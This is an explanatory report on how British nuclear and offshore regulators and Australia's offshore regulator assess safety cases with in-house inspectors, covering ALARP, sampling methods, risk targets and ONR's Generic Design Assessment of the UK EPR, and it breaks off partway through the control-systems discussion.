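# How nuclear and offshore regulators assess safety cases with their own inspectors, and what this would ask of an AI regulator

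## What a safety case is and who judges it

In Britain and Australia, a company that wants to run something that could kill many people, such as a nuclear reactor or an offshore oil platform, must argue in writing that it is safe. This argument is called a safety case, and state inspectors decide whether it is good enough. Governments now face the question of who should check the safety claims of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies still do much of the checking of their models themselves.

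A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an installation or activity is safe enough at a given stage of its life. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates Britain's nuclear sites. *Safety cases*, its June 2026 guide for inspectors, uses the term both for the full set of documents that make the argument and for any part of that set submitted to the regulator. A case may cover an entire site, one building or a single modification. The dutyholder, the organisation legally responsible for safety, writes and owns the case. It may hire consultants, but it must understand their work well enough to act on it, and it remains legally responsible.

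### Claims, arguments and evidence

ONR expects an inspector to be able to follow a trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence. A claim is an assertion about safety that the dutyholder must show to be true with suitable confidence. Evidence means facts such as test results, calculations and operating records, and an argument is the reasoning that connects them to the claim.

Take an invented example. A factory stores compressed air in a steel tank at 8 bar, roughly eight times atmospheric pressure. A controller switches the compressor off when the tank reaches 8 bar. If the pressure ever gets to 10 bar, a relief valve on top of the tank opens and lets air out. Part of the safety case might run as follows:

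- **Claim:** the tank will not burst if the controller fails and the compressor keeps running.
- **Argument:** the pressure would rise to 10 bar and open the relief valve. The valve releases air faster than the compressor can supply it, so the pressure would level off at about 11 bar. The tank can withstand 15.
- **Evidence:** the manufacturer's measurements of flow through the valve, the compressor's maximum output, the record of a test of the tank at 15 bar, and five years of annual checks in which the valve opened at the right pressure.

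An inspector could question this at several points. Damp air may have rusted the tank since its pressure test. A maintenance worker might shut off the pipe to the relief valve and forget to reopen it. The case also leaves out fire, which would both heat the air and weaken the steel. Good answers would change the plant as well as the document. For example, the factory might lock the pipe open and measure the steel's thickness every few years. ONR treats requirements of this kind (operating limits, maintenance, training, emergency plans) as outputs of a safety case, and a case that does not identify them clearly is deficient.

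Claims in real safety cases have the same form on a larger scale. One of ONR's examples is the claim that reactor fuel will keep its radioactive products sealed in during normal operation and anticipated faults. A claim like that depends on narrower claims, each with its own evidence. ONR does not prescribe a layout or notation, and it tells inspectors not to insist on one.

The case also changes over the plant's life. At the early design stage it is mostly a statement of intentions and principles, while a case for an operating plant needs fully developed arguments and evidence. The dutyholder then has to keep it up to date and review it as a whole, normally at least every ten years.

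ONR's guide has an appendix about a safety case that failed badly. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan with 14 service personnel. Charles Haddon-Cave QC, who led the independent review, criticised safety cases that set out to argue that an aircraft is safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe. Outside consultants with little practical knowledge of the aircraft often wrote such cases. Operators at the Nimrod's base did not know that its original safety case existed, and the full document was accessible from only one computer terminal, at the manufacturer, BAE Systems. Haddon-Cave also drew on an article by Tim Kelly of the University of York, who pointed out that writing a safety case and challenging one take different skills, and that the skills to challenge one are too often missing.

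### Goal-setting and prescriptive law

Safety law can be prescriptive or goal-setting. A prescriptive duty fixes the result or the means, for example with a numerical limit on radiation dose. A goal-setting duty states an aim, usually with some test of reasonableness, and lets the dutyholder choose how to reach it. A prescriptive rule for the air tank might require a relief valve of a stated size and a test every 12 months. A goal-setting duty would require the factory to reduce the risk from a burst as far as is reasonably practicable, which it could do by adding a second valve, using a compressor too weak to burst the tank, or moving the tank away from people.

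Britain adopted goal-setting regulation offshore after Lord Cullen's report on the Piper Alpha platform disaster. Mansfield (1992), writing during the change, explained that new goal-setting regulations would supplement the older prescriptive ones, and that operators would have to regulate themselves and demonstrate in a safety case that they were doing so. Australia's offshore regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA), works on the same principle. In *The safety case in context* (2022), NOPSEMA encourages operators to find their own solutions but warns that good industry practice will strongly influence its view of what is practicable.

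The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main regulator of workplace safety, explains in its staff guide *ALARP "at a glance"* that goals leave room for innovation but require both the dutyholder and the inspector to exercise judgement. An inspector can look for a valve that the law requires, but when the law sets only a goal, the inspector needs to see the dutyholder's reasons and know enough engineering to question them.

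### As low as reasonably practicable

The usual goal in both countries is to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. British statutes say "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators take to mean essentially the same thing. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The owner may decline a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avert. In HSE's example, spending £1 million is obviously disproportionate if it saves five staff from bruised knees, but obviously not if it prevents an explosion that could kill 150 people.

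Most decisions need no calculation because inspectors begin with relevant good practice, which means controls or standards that the regulator already accepts as meeting the duty in comparable circumstances. A dutyholder can do something different if it shows that the result is at least as safe. ONR's October 2025 guide, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, tells inspectors that best practice goes beyond what the law requires. When a technology is new or the circumstances are unusual, good practice is only a starting point, and the dutyholder has to work out what more it could do to reduce the risk and justify anything it leaves undone.

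A cost-benefit analysis can help with that justification. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views from an association of pipeline operators, puts the test as a formula. A measure is not worth doing for the risk reduction it achieves if

costs ÷ benefits > disproportion factor.

The factor has no official value. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about 2 for low risks and around 10 for higher ones. HSE still lists these figures as rules of thumb.

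Suppose the air tank has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bursting each year, a burst would kill ten workers, and the analysis values each death prevented at £2 million (a round figure for illustration). The expected loss is then 10 × £2 million ÷ 10,000, or £2,000 a year. Over the tank's remaining 25 years, the total is £50,000, though a full analysis would also discount future sums. A second relief valve that removed the whole risk would therefore bring a benefit of £50,000.

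If the valve costs £100,000, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, because the cost is twice the benefit. Under ALARP the factory still has to fit it, since 2 is below the factor of 3 for workers. If the only remedy costs £400,000, the ratio is 8 and the factory has a case for declining. But if the ten people at risk are neighbours who already face a high risk, the factor may be as high as 10, and the factory may have to pay for the £400,000 remedy too.

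The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the true chance of a burst is 1 in 1,000, the benefit rises to £500,000 and even the £400,000 remedy passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. HSE therefore wants dutyholders to vary their assumptions and show how the result changes, especially when they use the analysis to argue against a measure. Neither HSE nor ONR accepts a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument, and a dutyholder cannot use one to undermine established good practice. ONR also disregards whether a dutyholder can afford a measure, so a small company must meet the same standard as a large one.

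NOPSEMA's overview describes the balance more simply, without the word "gross". Under that description, operators must add controls until other issues, such as cost, outweigh the benefit of adding more. Some risk remains under either wording, and HSE reminds its staff that accidents will sometimes happen even where a dutyholder has done everything the law requires.

### The three regulators

Some activities are dangerous enough that the law requires permission in advance. British regulators call this permissioning. Under HSE's *Permissioning and licensing*, such an activity may start or continue only when the regulator consents, grants a licence or accepts a safety case.

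ONR, the statutory regulator of licensed nuclear sites in Great Britain since 2014, uses licences and consents. The map in ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) shows about three dozen licensed sites, including power stations, the Sellafield complex, submarine yards and the atomic weapons sites at Aldermaston and Burghfield. A company must hold a site licence before it installs or operates a reactor. The licence carries 36 standard conditions, and condition 23 requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Even with a licence, the company needs ONR's permission to proceed past certain stages, called hold points. Typical hold points are the first structural concrete for a building that matters to nuclear safety and the first self-sustaining chain reaction. A consent is ONR's formal written permission under a power in the licence conditions.

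In Britain, HSE and a government environmental regulator jointly regulate major accident hazards on offshore oil and gas installations as the Offshore Major Accident Regulator. HSE is responsible for health and safety. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, a safety case becomes the installation's "current safety case" when the regulator accepts it. The dutyholder is the operator of a production installation or the owner of a non-production installation, such as a mobile drilling rig.

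NOPSEMA likewise accepts or rejects safety cases for facilities in Australia's Commonwealth waters. The International Regulators' Forum's *Australia Member Country Profile 2024* lists about 33 platforms, 8 floating production or storage vessels, 7 mobile drilling units, 6 other vessels and 91 pipelines under the regime. According to NOPSEMA's *Safety Case Lifecycle Management*, only a registered operator may submit a case. Once NOPSEMA has accepted the case, nobody may do work on the facility that is contrary to it, and the operator must revise it within five years.

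### Who does the judging

At all three regulators, in-house inspectors judge the safety case, even where contractors advise them. NOPSEMA's *Offshore petroleum safety case approvals* (2023) describes dedicated teams of technical experts with long experience of the offshore industry. A lead assessor judges whether the case is adequate, and during the assessment NOPSEMA can send the operator written requests for more information. Its inspectors later visit the facility to check that the operator is doing what it promised in the case. ONR's inspectors sample a case, examining chosen parts in depth without trying to check all of it. The dutyholder remains responsible for safety throughout, and a court may make the final decision on whether it has reduced a risk far enough.

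Other people usually check a case before the state does, starting with the dutyholder's own reviewers. Licence condition 13 requires a nuclear licensee to have a nuclear safety committee, and ONR asks licence applicants to describe their arrangements for independent challenge, including any "internal regulator" within the company. These reviewers know the plant well and can send back a weak case early. But they owe their positions to the company whose plans they may delay.

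Hired third parties provide a further check offshore. British dutyholders must have a verification scheme, in which an independent and competent person examines the equipment that could cause a major accident or is there to prevent one. To count as independent under the 2015 regulations, verifiers may not examine anything they are or have been responsible for, and must be far enough removed from the management system responsible for it to stay objective. Australia uses validators in a comparable role for proposed facilities and significant changes to existing ones. When NOPSEMA requests a validation, the operator cannot submit its safety case until it has agreed with NOPSEMA what the validation will cover. The validator examines plant and equipment, including control systems, but not procedures.

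A state can also delegate the decision itself. Many countries authorise classification societies, private bodies that survey ships, to issue safety certificates on the government's behalf, and the European Union relies on "notified bodies" to certify many medical devices. The shipowner or manufacturer normally pays the body and can often choose among several. Offshore verifiers and validators cannot accept a safety case. HSE and NOPSEMA can use their findings as evidence, but make that decision themselves.

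## How an ONR inspector assesses a safety case

A nuclear safety case may rest on thousands of pages of calculations and test reports, and an inspector can seldom check them all. *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment*, by ONR principal inspector Dallas (2022), explains to ONR's inspectors how to reach a sound judgement from part of a case. The guidance covers every kind of document that dutyholders submit, including security plans.

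Suppose a licensee uses a crane to lift steel flasks of spent reactor fuel, and wants to replace its 50-tonne flasks with 60-tonne ones. ONR has decided that the change needs its permission. In the safety case, the licensee claims that the crane will not drop a flask because it has two brakes, either of which can hold the load alone.

### Before the detailed reading

Before ONR assesses a safety case, Dallas expects the licensee to have put it through its internal checks, such as peer review and its nuclear safety committee, and to have approved it. If a decision is urgent, ONR may begin while those checks are under way, but the inspector must base the final assessment on the approved version. Without that rule, licensees could rely on ONR to find their mistakes.

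ONR does not assess everything it receives, and chooses mainly by how much a submission matters to safety. An inspector who takes one on has to establish what decision the assessment will inform, whether they have the right expertise, and where other specialists' work begins. Dallas asks inspectors to settle these boundaries at the outset. Otherwise, a mechanical engineer might assume that a colleague in control systems is assessing the switch that applies a crane's brakes, while the colleague assumes the mechanical engineer is doing it.

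The licensee may present its case at a meeting, which helps the inspector understand it faster. Since the case is meant for the licensee's own staff, the inspector should first consider whether it serves them. The inspector also considers whether the document is coherent and detailed enough to assess. Dallas advises caution when a case has vast amounts of evidence but little argument, or long arguments but little evidence. An inspector can reject a poor submission but has to tell the licensee exactly what is wrong with it.

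Before reading much further, the inspector works out what a good case should contain. For the crane, the list might include a worn brake, a broken rope, a power cut during a lift, a mistake by the driver, an earthquake, and whatever lies beneath the flask's route. The inspector then checks the case against the list. If the route passes over a cooling-water pipe that the case never mentions, an inspector who hadn't made a list first might not notice the omission. Dallas warns that omissions are often the most serious shortcomings, and asks inspectors to repeat the exercise as they learn more about the plant.

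### Sampling and the "deep thin slice"

The inspector looks broadly at the main claims and then spends most of the time on parts of the case that are important, novel or uncertain. The inspector may also sample a few less important parts. Dallas particularly recommends the "deep thin slice", in which the inspector picks a narrow topic and traces it through the references back to the original evidence.

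In the crane's safety case, the inspector might pick the claim that either brake can hold 60 tonnes. The claim depends on a calculation, which takes its friction value from a report by the brake's manufacturer. The manufacturer measured friction on new brake linings, but the linings on this crane are nine years old. After reading perhaps 30 pages, the inspector has found a gap in the evidence for the most important claim in the case.

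The licensee's engineers may have used as-new figures elsewhere too, so the inspector looks at how they treated the rope and the hook. Dallas thinks a weakness is most unlikely to be isolated. The inspector needs to check these extra samples only for the weakness already found.

For most inspections of plant and records, Dallas considers three or four samples sufficient. The inspector should normally choose them, so that the dutyholder cannot offer its best work. If half of a licensee's maintenance records contain an error and the inspector picks four at random, the chance of finding an error is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. If only one record in ten contains an error, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Four samples will therefore usually reveal a bad system but miss a rare mistake. Inspectors improve the odds by looking where a mistake would matter most, but ONR still depends on the licensee's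 own checks to catch isolated errors.

Licensees often want a quick answer. If the new flasks arrive in six weeks, ONR may move the crane case up the queue. According to Dallas, the licensee's deadline may affect the priority of the work but not its scope or depth. The advice is slightly different for an inspector who is simply short of time, who may look at fewer areas but must examine each one as thoroughly as before. The two situations may be hard to tell apart in practice, since a licensee's deadline is one reason an inspector runs short of time.

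### Questions, spoken assurances and the real plant

The inspector now has questions for the licensee, and some of the answers will come in conversation. Dallas advises caution when somebody at a meeting expects the inspector to take their word for something. If the point is key to the judgement, the inspector should ask for the documents. Where no documents exist, the inspector may still accept the assurance if at least one of these conditions holds:

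- The case would stand without it.
- It is simple enough that the two people are unlikely to misunderstand each other.
- It is a matter of fact and does not depend on the speaker's opinion.
- The speaker is competent, well informed and authorised to give it, and is not repeating what someone else said.
- ONR has already established the point in earlier work.

An inspector would probably accept a maintenance manager's word that a spare brake is in the stores, but not that either brake can hold 60 tonnes, because the whole case depends on that. The licensee has to supply evidence for such a central claim, if necessary by repeating the original test. When an inspector does accept an assurance, the written record should name the person who gave it, so that the statement can be traced and the speaker is reminded that they are answering for the licensee.

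The licensee may accept a concern and then ask what would satisfy the inspector. Dallas wants inspectors to help by explaining what the law requires and encouraging a workable solution, but not to prescribe one, since the licensee has to take responsibility for what it decides to do. An inspector who designed the new brake test would also later have to judge their own design.

The inspector should also check important claims against the plant, preferably by visiting it, because a safety case may describe an intended condition that the plant never fully reached. In the crane building, the inspector could read the last few brake test records, watch a lift and ask the driver what happens if the power fails. They might learn that technicians always test the two brakes together, so nobody knows whether either would hold a flask alone. If the licensee is not following procedures that its case relies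 on, the site inspector has to decide whether to take enforcement action.

### How the Nimrod case could look complete

The RAF Nimrod that was lost in 2006 had a safety case. ONR's guide on safety cases reproduces Charles Haddon-Cave's list of the faults common to poor cases like the Nimrod's, and several of them would make a case look more thorough than it was. Some documents were long and impenetrably detailed, partly to justify the consultants' invoices and partly for what Haddon-Cave called the "thud factor". They gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Cases for old aircraft described them as they were originally designed and ignored how they had aged.

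Auditors did not necessarily catch these faults, because they tended to look at the process for producing a safety case and not at its substance. An auditor who checks only the process can confirm that engineers have filled in every section and signed every form without finding out whether the claims are true.

Haddon-Cave also endorsed Tim Kelly's list of traps. In one, a diagram contains the claim that the engineers have acceptably mitigated all identified hazards, and refers the reader to a hazard log where the argument is much less straightforward. Kelly also warned that complex, coloured diagrams of an argument can give both their makers and readers too much confidence. An inspector taking a deep thin slice would open the log and follow several hazards to the evidence. A list of expected hazards, written beforehand, would help the inspector notice any that the log left out.

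ONR adds warning signs from its own experience of nuclear cases. Some writers play down difficulties, reflecting a "good news culture". Some put off easily fixed problems to a future action plan with no firm dates. Others add the argument that risks are as low as reasonably practicable after the decisions have been made, or use a probability calculation to justify doing nothing without mentioning the calculation's limitations.

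### The Safety Assessment Principles and technical guides

The inspector still needs a standard for judging whether the crane case is good enough. The law sets only a general one, that the licensee must have an adequate safety case and must reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable. ONR adds the detail in its Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs), which its inspectors use to judge nuclear safety cases. The first edition appeared in 1979. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) took account of lessons from the Fukushima accident. It is 225 pages long and covers subjects from site selection to decommissioning.

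Technical assessment guides (TAGs) tell inspectors how to apply the principles to one subject. The guides on safety cases and on reducing risks are both TAGs, as is Dallas's. Under the principle of defence in depth, for example, a plant should have several independent barriers so that a single failure does not lead to an accident. An inspector applying this principle would ask whether one fault could disable both of the crane's brakes. The inspector would consult the TAGs and engineering standards for more detailed expectations about lifting equipment.

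Most of the SAPs are not law. ONR uses "must" for a few fundamental principles that closely reflect legal duties and "should" for nearly all the others. Inspectors choose which of these other principles fit the plant they are assessing. A principle about reactor cores does not apply to a waste store, and a plant from the 1960s may be unable to meet a principle that a new one could meet easily. A dutyholder may also take a different approach if it can show an equivalent level of safety, though ONR may examine such a case in greater depth.

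This freedom has limits. The owner of an old plant might argue that an improvement is not worth making because the plant will soon close. Under the 2014 edition, inspectors should accept an argument based mainly on a short remaining life only if the closing date is irrevocably fixed. Otherwise they should assume at least ten more years of operation, which may well justify an improvement that looks too expensive for two years of benefit.

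### How good practice becomes a benchmark

The inspector usually decides what is reasonably practicable by comparing the case with relevant good practice. *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, a set of nine principles that the British government issued in February 2026, also describes relevant good practice as the usual way to meet the duty.

Suppose other licensees who lift similar flasks fit an emergency brake directly to the drum that winds the rope, and ONR has accepted this as meeting the duty. The inspector can then ask why this crane has no such brake. The licensee could fit one, or show that it has made the lift just as safe in another way, perhaps by keeping the flask low enough to survive a fall. Otherwise, it has to show that the cost of the brake would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The inspector can use engineering evidence to argue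 about each of these answers, which would be difficult with only the words "reasonably practicable" to go on.

Dallas asks inspectors to state explicitly how far a case meets relevant good practice. A general remark that it meets "the intent of the SAPs" is not enough. The method helps inspectors least with new technology, because nobody has yet established good practice for it.

ONR has recently become more careful about what it counts as good practice. In 2014 it described the safety levels agreed by western European nuclear regulators as relevant good practice, and Dallas names the SAPs and TAGs as key written sources of such practice. ONR's 2026 guidance calls both the European levels and the SAPs sources of *potential* good practice. Before relying on either, an inspector must consider whether it is relevant to the plant.

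On 30 September 2026 ONR announced a policy called *Using relevant good practice in regulatory judgement*. The announcement, which a news site reposted with Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026), describes relevant good practice as a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe. Inspectors may draw on official codes of practice, published guidance, and industry and international sources, including some from outside the nuclear sector. ONR was responding to a government review that called for genuinely non-prescriptive regulation, and it presents the policy as a way to regulate efficiently without lowering standards.

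### Working with a numerical risk target

The SAPs also contain numerical targets, which help inspectors decide where to concentrate. Each target has two levels of risk. ONR regards risk above the higher level, the Basic Safety Level, as unacceptable. It does not normally press for improvements when risk is below the lower level, the Basic Safety Objective. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a draft for consultation, renames the lower level the Regulatory Focus Level.

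One target is for a person's yearly risk of dying from radiation because of an accident on the site. The Basic Safety Level is 1 in 10,000 a year, or 100 in a million, and the lower level is 1 in a million. To compare a plant with the target, the dutyholder estimates how often each kind of accident will happen, multiplies that by the chance that it kills the person, and adds up the results. The table shows this calculation for a worker in the crane building, using invented figures.

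| Accident | Expected frequency | Chance of a fatal dose to the worker | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crane drops a flask, which breaks open | Once in 10,000 years | 1 in 5 | 20 in a million |
| Fire spreads radioactive dust | Once in 1,000 years | 1 in 100 | 10 in a million |
| Fuel storage pond loses its water | Once in 100,000 years | 1 in 2 | 5 in a million |
| **Total** | | | **35 in a million** |

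A total of 35 in a million lies between the two levels, so the inspector still asks whether the licensee has followed relevant good practice and whether it could reasonably do more. An emergency brake that halved the risk from a dropped flask would reduce the total to 25 in a million, and the licensee would have to fit it unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to that reduction.

**Above the Basic Safety Level.** Suppose that neither brake can reliably hold a flask alone, and that this makes a drop five times as likely. The first line of the table rises to 100 in a million and the total to 115, which is above the Basic Safety Level. ONR would not expect a licensee to start a new activity at that risk, and here the licensee could keep using the lighter flasks. An existing plant may exceed the level because its designers worked to older standards or because it has deteriorated. It should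 keep operating only if its owner shows that nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term and has a clear plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible. Otherwise the inspector should consider restricting the work or shutting down the plant.

An office worker at the far end of the site might face a total risk of 0.5 in a million, which is below the lower level. The inspector would check that this estimate was credible and then spend their time elsewhere. The licensee still has a legal duty to reduce the risk, as the 2014 edition makes explicit.

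The inspector also has to check how the licensee reached the total. If the licensee has assumed that the worker spends only one hour a day near the crane, it needs a rule that keeps the worker away for the rest of the day. A yearly figure can also be low even when part of the year is dangerous. A month of work at a risk rate of 1 in 1,000 a year adds only about 1 in 12,000 to the year's total, which on its own is just below the Basic Safety Level. Under the draft, a licensee may not rely on such averaging alone and has to justify the month itself, with suitable controls and a way to recover if something goes wrong.

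ONR took the structure of the targets from a wider British framework on the tolerability of risk. The levels have no legal status, and ONR does not treat them as enough on their own to demand a particular action.

### The written judgement

When the work is finished, the inspector writes an assessment report, recommends a decision and rates the submission green, amber or red. By then, the inspector should already have raised any serious concerns with the colleague responsible for the permission. ONR may require some improvements before it agrees to the change. In the crane case, the licensee might have to replace the linings and test each brake separately before it lifts a 60-tonne flask. ONR could let it deal with smaller points later, under an agreed plan.

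ONR peer-reviews these reports internally and has a procedure for resolving differences of professional opinion. A court could also review the decision, and a public inquiry might examine it after an accident. An inspector can be wrong and still meet the standard that Dallas says would then apply, which is the assessment that a reasonable person with suitable qualifications and experience would have carried out, using discretion within the law.

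Dallas calls a full written record "of paramount importance". An accident may happen many years after the assessment, when the inspector has retired or forgotten the details. The report must identify the documents the inspector relied on, and ONR must be able to find them again. A good record would show which parts of the crane case the inspector examined, and therefore which parts nobody at ONR had checked.

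### The 2026 revision and AI-written safety cases

ONR is replacing the 2014 principles. It began the review in 2025 and originally planned to publish the new version in summer 2026. The public consultation ran from 27 July to 18 September 2026, and ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected publication date. More changes may follow, since ONR intends to update the risk framework after a government expert panel reports on what level of nuclear risk is tolerable.

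The draft is about half as long as the 2014 edition. ONR has merged overlapping principles and removed many that dealt with specific hazards or materials, including those on the graphite cores of Britain's older gas-cooled reactors. General principles on how materials behave would cover graphite instead. Designers would have more freedom to propose something new, but assessments would depend more on the judgement of individual inspectors and on the TAGs. The draft also renumbers the principles, so a reference to one needs to name the edition. For example, the principle that the dutyholder owns the safety case is SC.8 in the 2014 edition and SC.2 in the draft.

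The change from "objective" to "focus level" is partly a matter of wording. ONR wants to make clear that inspectors use these numbers to decide where to spend their time, and that they are not targets for dutyholders. But in its consultation document, ONR (2026) also proposes higher values for several radiation doses. The lower level would rise from 0.1 to 0.5 millisieverts a year for employees on the site who do not work with radiation, and from 0.02 to 0.1 for people outside the site. ONR considers the new values proportionate, and notes that the official code of practice expects employers to make doses above 1 millisievert a year unlikely for employees who do not work with radiation. Inspectors would still stop asking for improvements at doses five times higher than before. The levels for the risk of death in the crane example would stay the same.

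ONR has updated its TAG on safety cases. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) explains that the new guide replaces two older ones and should help dutyholders return to practical documents that they use to run a plant. ONR added guidance on artificial intelligence but otherwise made no fundamental change to the standards it expects.

Under that guidance, a safety case should make clear where and how the dutyholder has used AI, for example to draft text, put together arguments or carry out safety analysis. The dutyholder also has to make sure the material is fit for purpose. Under the draft SAPs, which are somewhat narrower, the reader should know where AI has substantially influenced the content or analysis. ONR itself used AI, with human oversight, to help draft the new principles.

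Neither document gives inspectors a special method for testing AI-written material. They can still trace a claim to its evidence and ask the licensee's engineers to explain it. An engineer who cannot explain an argument about the brakes does not understand the case well enough to own it, whether a consultant or an AI system wrote the text. Inspectors will learn less than they used to from how the document looks, because AI makes it easy to produce a long, orderly safety case with every expected heading.

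## Assessing a reactor design by technical discipline

A specialist in lifting equipment can judge most of the safety case for a crane, but a reactor's safety case covers welds, software, earthquakes and the behaviour of tired operators, which is too much for any single inspector. ONR therefore divides the case among specialists and has to make sure their separate judgements fit together.

ONR does this on the largest scale in Generic Design Assessment (GDA), its voluntary assessment of a reactor design before anyone has chosen a site. The process began in 2007 with four designs, two of which were later withdrawn by their designers. A government minister asks the regulators to start, and the designer pays ONR's costs. ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) explains that starting early helps because a designer can change a proposal more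 easily than a building or an expensive component.

If ONR is satisfied, it issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation, which is valid for ten years but is not legally binding. A company that wants to build the reactor still needs a site licence and ONR's permission to start construction, but ONR will not reassess what it has already accepted unless something changes.

### Twenty-two topics

For a full assessment, ONR typically divides the safety case into 22 technical topics. Fault studies specialists examine what happens in the reactor when something goes wrong, and structural integrity specialists assess whether its vessels and pipes will stay intact. Control and instrumentation covers the sensors, computers and displays that run the reactor and shut it down. Human factors covers the tasks people have to perform under the safety case. Other topics include chemistry, fire, radioactive waste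 and security. The environment agencies assess environmental protection separately.

Most of ONR's specialists ask whether the designer has reduced risk to as low as reasonably practicable. Its security specialists instead judge whether the defences are adequate against a threat that the government defines. They use a different test because an attacker plans around the defences, and nobody can estimate the probability of an attack as they can for a broken pipe.

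Dividing the work lets an expert examine each part in detail, but the experts can miss a mistake that involves more than one part. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks, and the fault analysis assumes that emergency water reaches the reactor within 40 seconds. The control system takes 5 seconds to detect the break, a diesel generator then takes 20 seconds to start, and the pump takes another 20 to reach full flow. The water therefore arrives after 45 seconds, which is 5 seconds too late. Specialists in control, electrical and mechanical engineering might each find the delay in their own area normal, and the fault analyst might find no error in the fault calculation.

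### Steps, queries and issues

GDA now has three steps. The times are ONR's indicative ones for a designer that submits good documents promptly.

| Step | What ONR does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initiation | Agrees the scope and timetable, and reviews the designer's own list of gaps in its case | 12 months |
| 2. Fundamental assessment | Examines the main claims, methods and standards for anything that could rule the design out | 12 months |
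| 3. Detailed assessment | Samples the evidence in depth, and may run its own calculations | 24 months |

A designer may stop after Step 2 and receive a statement of ONR's findings so far. Only Step 3 can lead to a Design Acceptance Confirmation.

Inspectors put their questions to the designer at three levels:

- **Regulatory Query:** a request for clarification or more information, which need not mean that anything is wrong.
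- **Regulatory Observation:** a potential shortfall that the designer must do new work to resolve.
- **Regulatory Issue:** a serious shortfall that could prevent ONR from accepting the design.

An inspector can turn a query into an observation or an issue if the answer is poor, or start with one of these if the problem is serious enough. The designer has to respond to either with a plan for resolving it. ONR publishes the observations and issues after removing commercial secrets and security information.

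If significant problems remain at the end of Step 3 but the designer has a credible plan for solving them, ONR can issue an interim confirmation and list the problems as "GDA Issues". It will not consider allowing construction that matters to nuclear safety until the designer or a future licensee has resolved them. ONR leaves smaller matters to the licensee as "Assessment Findings", often because the answer depends on the site or on a supplier's final design.

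Inspectors can find many serious problems within a single discipline. ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) covers the UK EPR, a large reactor from the French companies EDF and Areva. Control and instrumentation inspectors raised one Regulatory Issue and six GDA Issues, besides their queries and observations. They also worked on two GDA Issues shared with other disciplines. The Regulatory Issue contained 18 draft actions for the designers.

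### From many reports to one decision

Each specialist writes a report with a conclusion on their own topic. The control systems inspector, for example, found the UK EPR suitable for construction with respect to the adequacy of its control and instrumentation. Dallas explains that, for ONR permissions in general, such assessments feed into a project assessment report or similar record, where ONR states and justifies a single decision.

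ONR's inspectors look for an overall balance of safety and do not require a design to satisfy every principle separately. But an unacceptable shortfall in one topic can stop the whole design, however good the specialists' reports on other topics are. If the designer disagrees, it can take its objection up to the Chief Nuclear Inspector and then ask for a formal review of how ONR reached the decision.

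Several of ONR's rules help its specialists assess the same design. The designer has to freeze the design at an agreed date and keep a list of the current documents. Otherwise, the fault analyst might assess last year's pump design while the mechanical engineer assesses this year's. All topics also move to the next step together, so ONR will not begin detailed work on control systems while the fault analysis they depend on is still incomplete at the previous step.

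The designer must also record the assumptions in its safety case and apply them consistently across its documents. In the example of the broken pipe, the 40 seconds should appear there as a requirement for the people who design the control system, generator and pump. ONR checks the designer's arrangements for this in Step 1 and later checks how well they work. But inspectors only sample the case, so they may never add up the three delays themselves.

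Some proposals leave out too much for the specialists to reach a sensible judgement. ONR will not use GDA to assess a novel control system on its own, because its inspectors would not have the analysis of the surrounding plant. It may assess one module of a multi-module reactor, but it will not issue a Design Acceptance Confirmation if the designer leaves out how the modules affect each other.

For the UK EPR, ONR also wrote a report on cross-cutting topics, including design changes and the classification of equipment by its importance to safety. Classification had first come up as a problem with the control systems. When inspectors realised it affected other disciplines, they pursued it as a shared observation and later as a shared GDA Issue.

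"Smart devices", which are sensors, relays and other equipment with small computers inside, caused a less obvious problem. A pump may arrive from its manufacturer with several of them, so a mechanical engineer may be the first to see a device that needs a software specialist. If two safety systems that are supposed to back each other up use the same model of device, a single programming error could disable both. ONR's control systems inspector made the designers explain how they would find and justify smart devices in important systems.

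The form for a GDA Issue has a field for related technical areas. In ONR's *Design Information for Non-Computerised Safety System Required*, which concerns a new backup system for the UK EPR, the entry is "None". The field helps only if the person filling it in has already noticed the connection.

### What was wrong with the UK EPR's control systems

Inspectors at HSE's Nuclear Directorate, which became ONR in 2011, did the early assessment work on the UK EPR. Similar reactors were already under construction at Olkiluoto in Finland and Flamanville in France.

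The British design relied on two computer platforms. Teleperm XS ran the protection system, which would shut down the reactor in an emergency. Siemens' SPPA-T2000 ran much of the plant's ordinary control equipment and provided backup protection. The inspectors discussed their concerns with the designers in January 2009 and raised a Regulatory Issue on 16 April. In the letter, HSE's *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture* (2009), they called the arrangement "overly complex".

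Their first objection was to the connections between systems. Nuclear engineers put equipment into safety classes, with Class 1 for the most important. In Britain, a Class 1 system can normally send information to lower-class systems but not receive instructions from them over the network. In the UK EPR, lower-class systems could send signals, such as permission for an action, that affected Class 1 systems. A fault in an ordinary control computer might therefore interfere with the system meant to protect the reactor from that fault.

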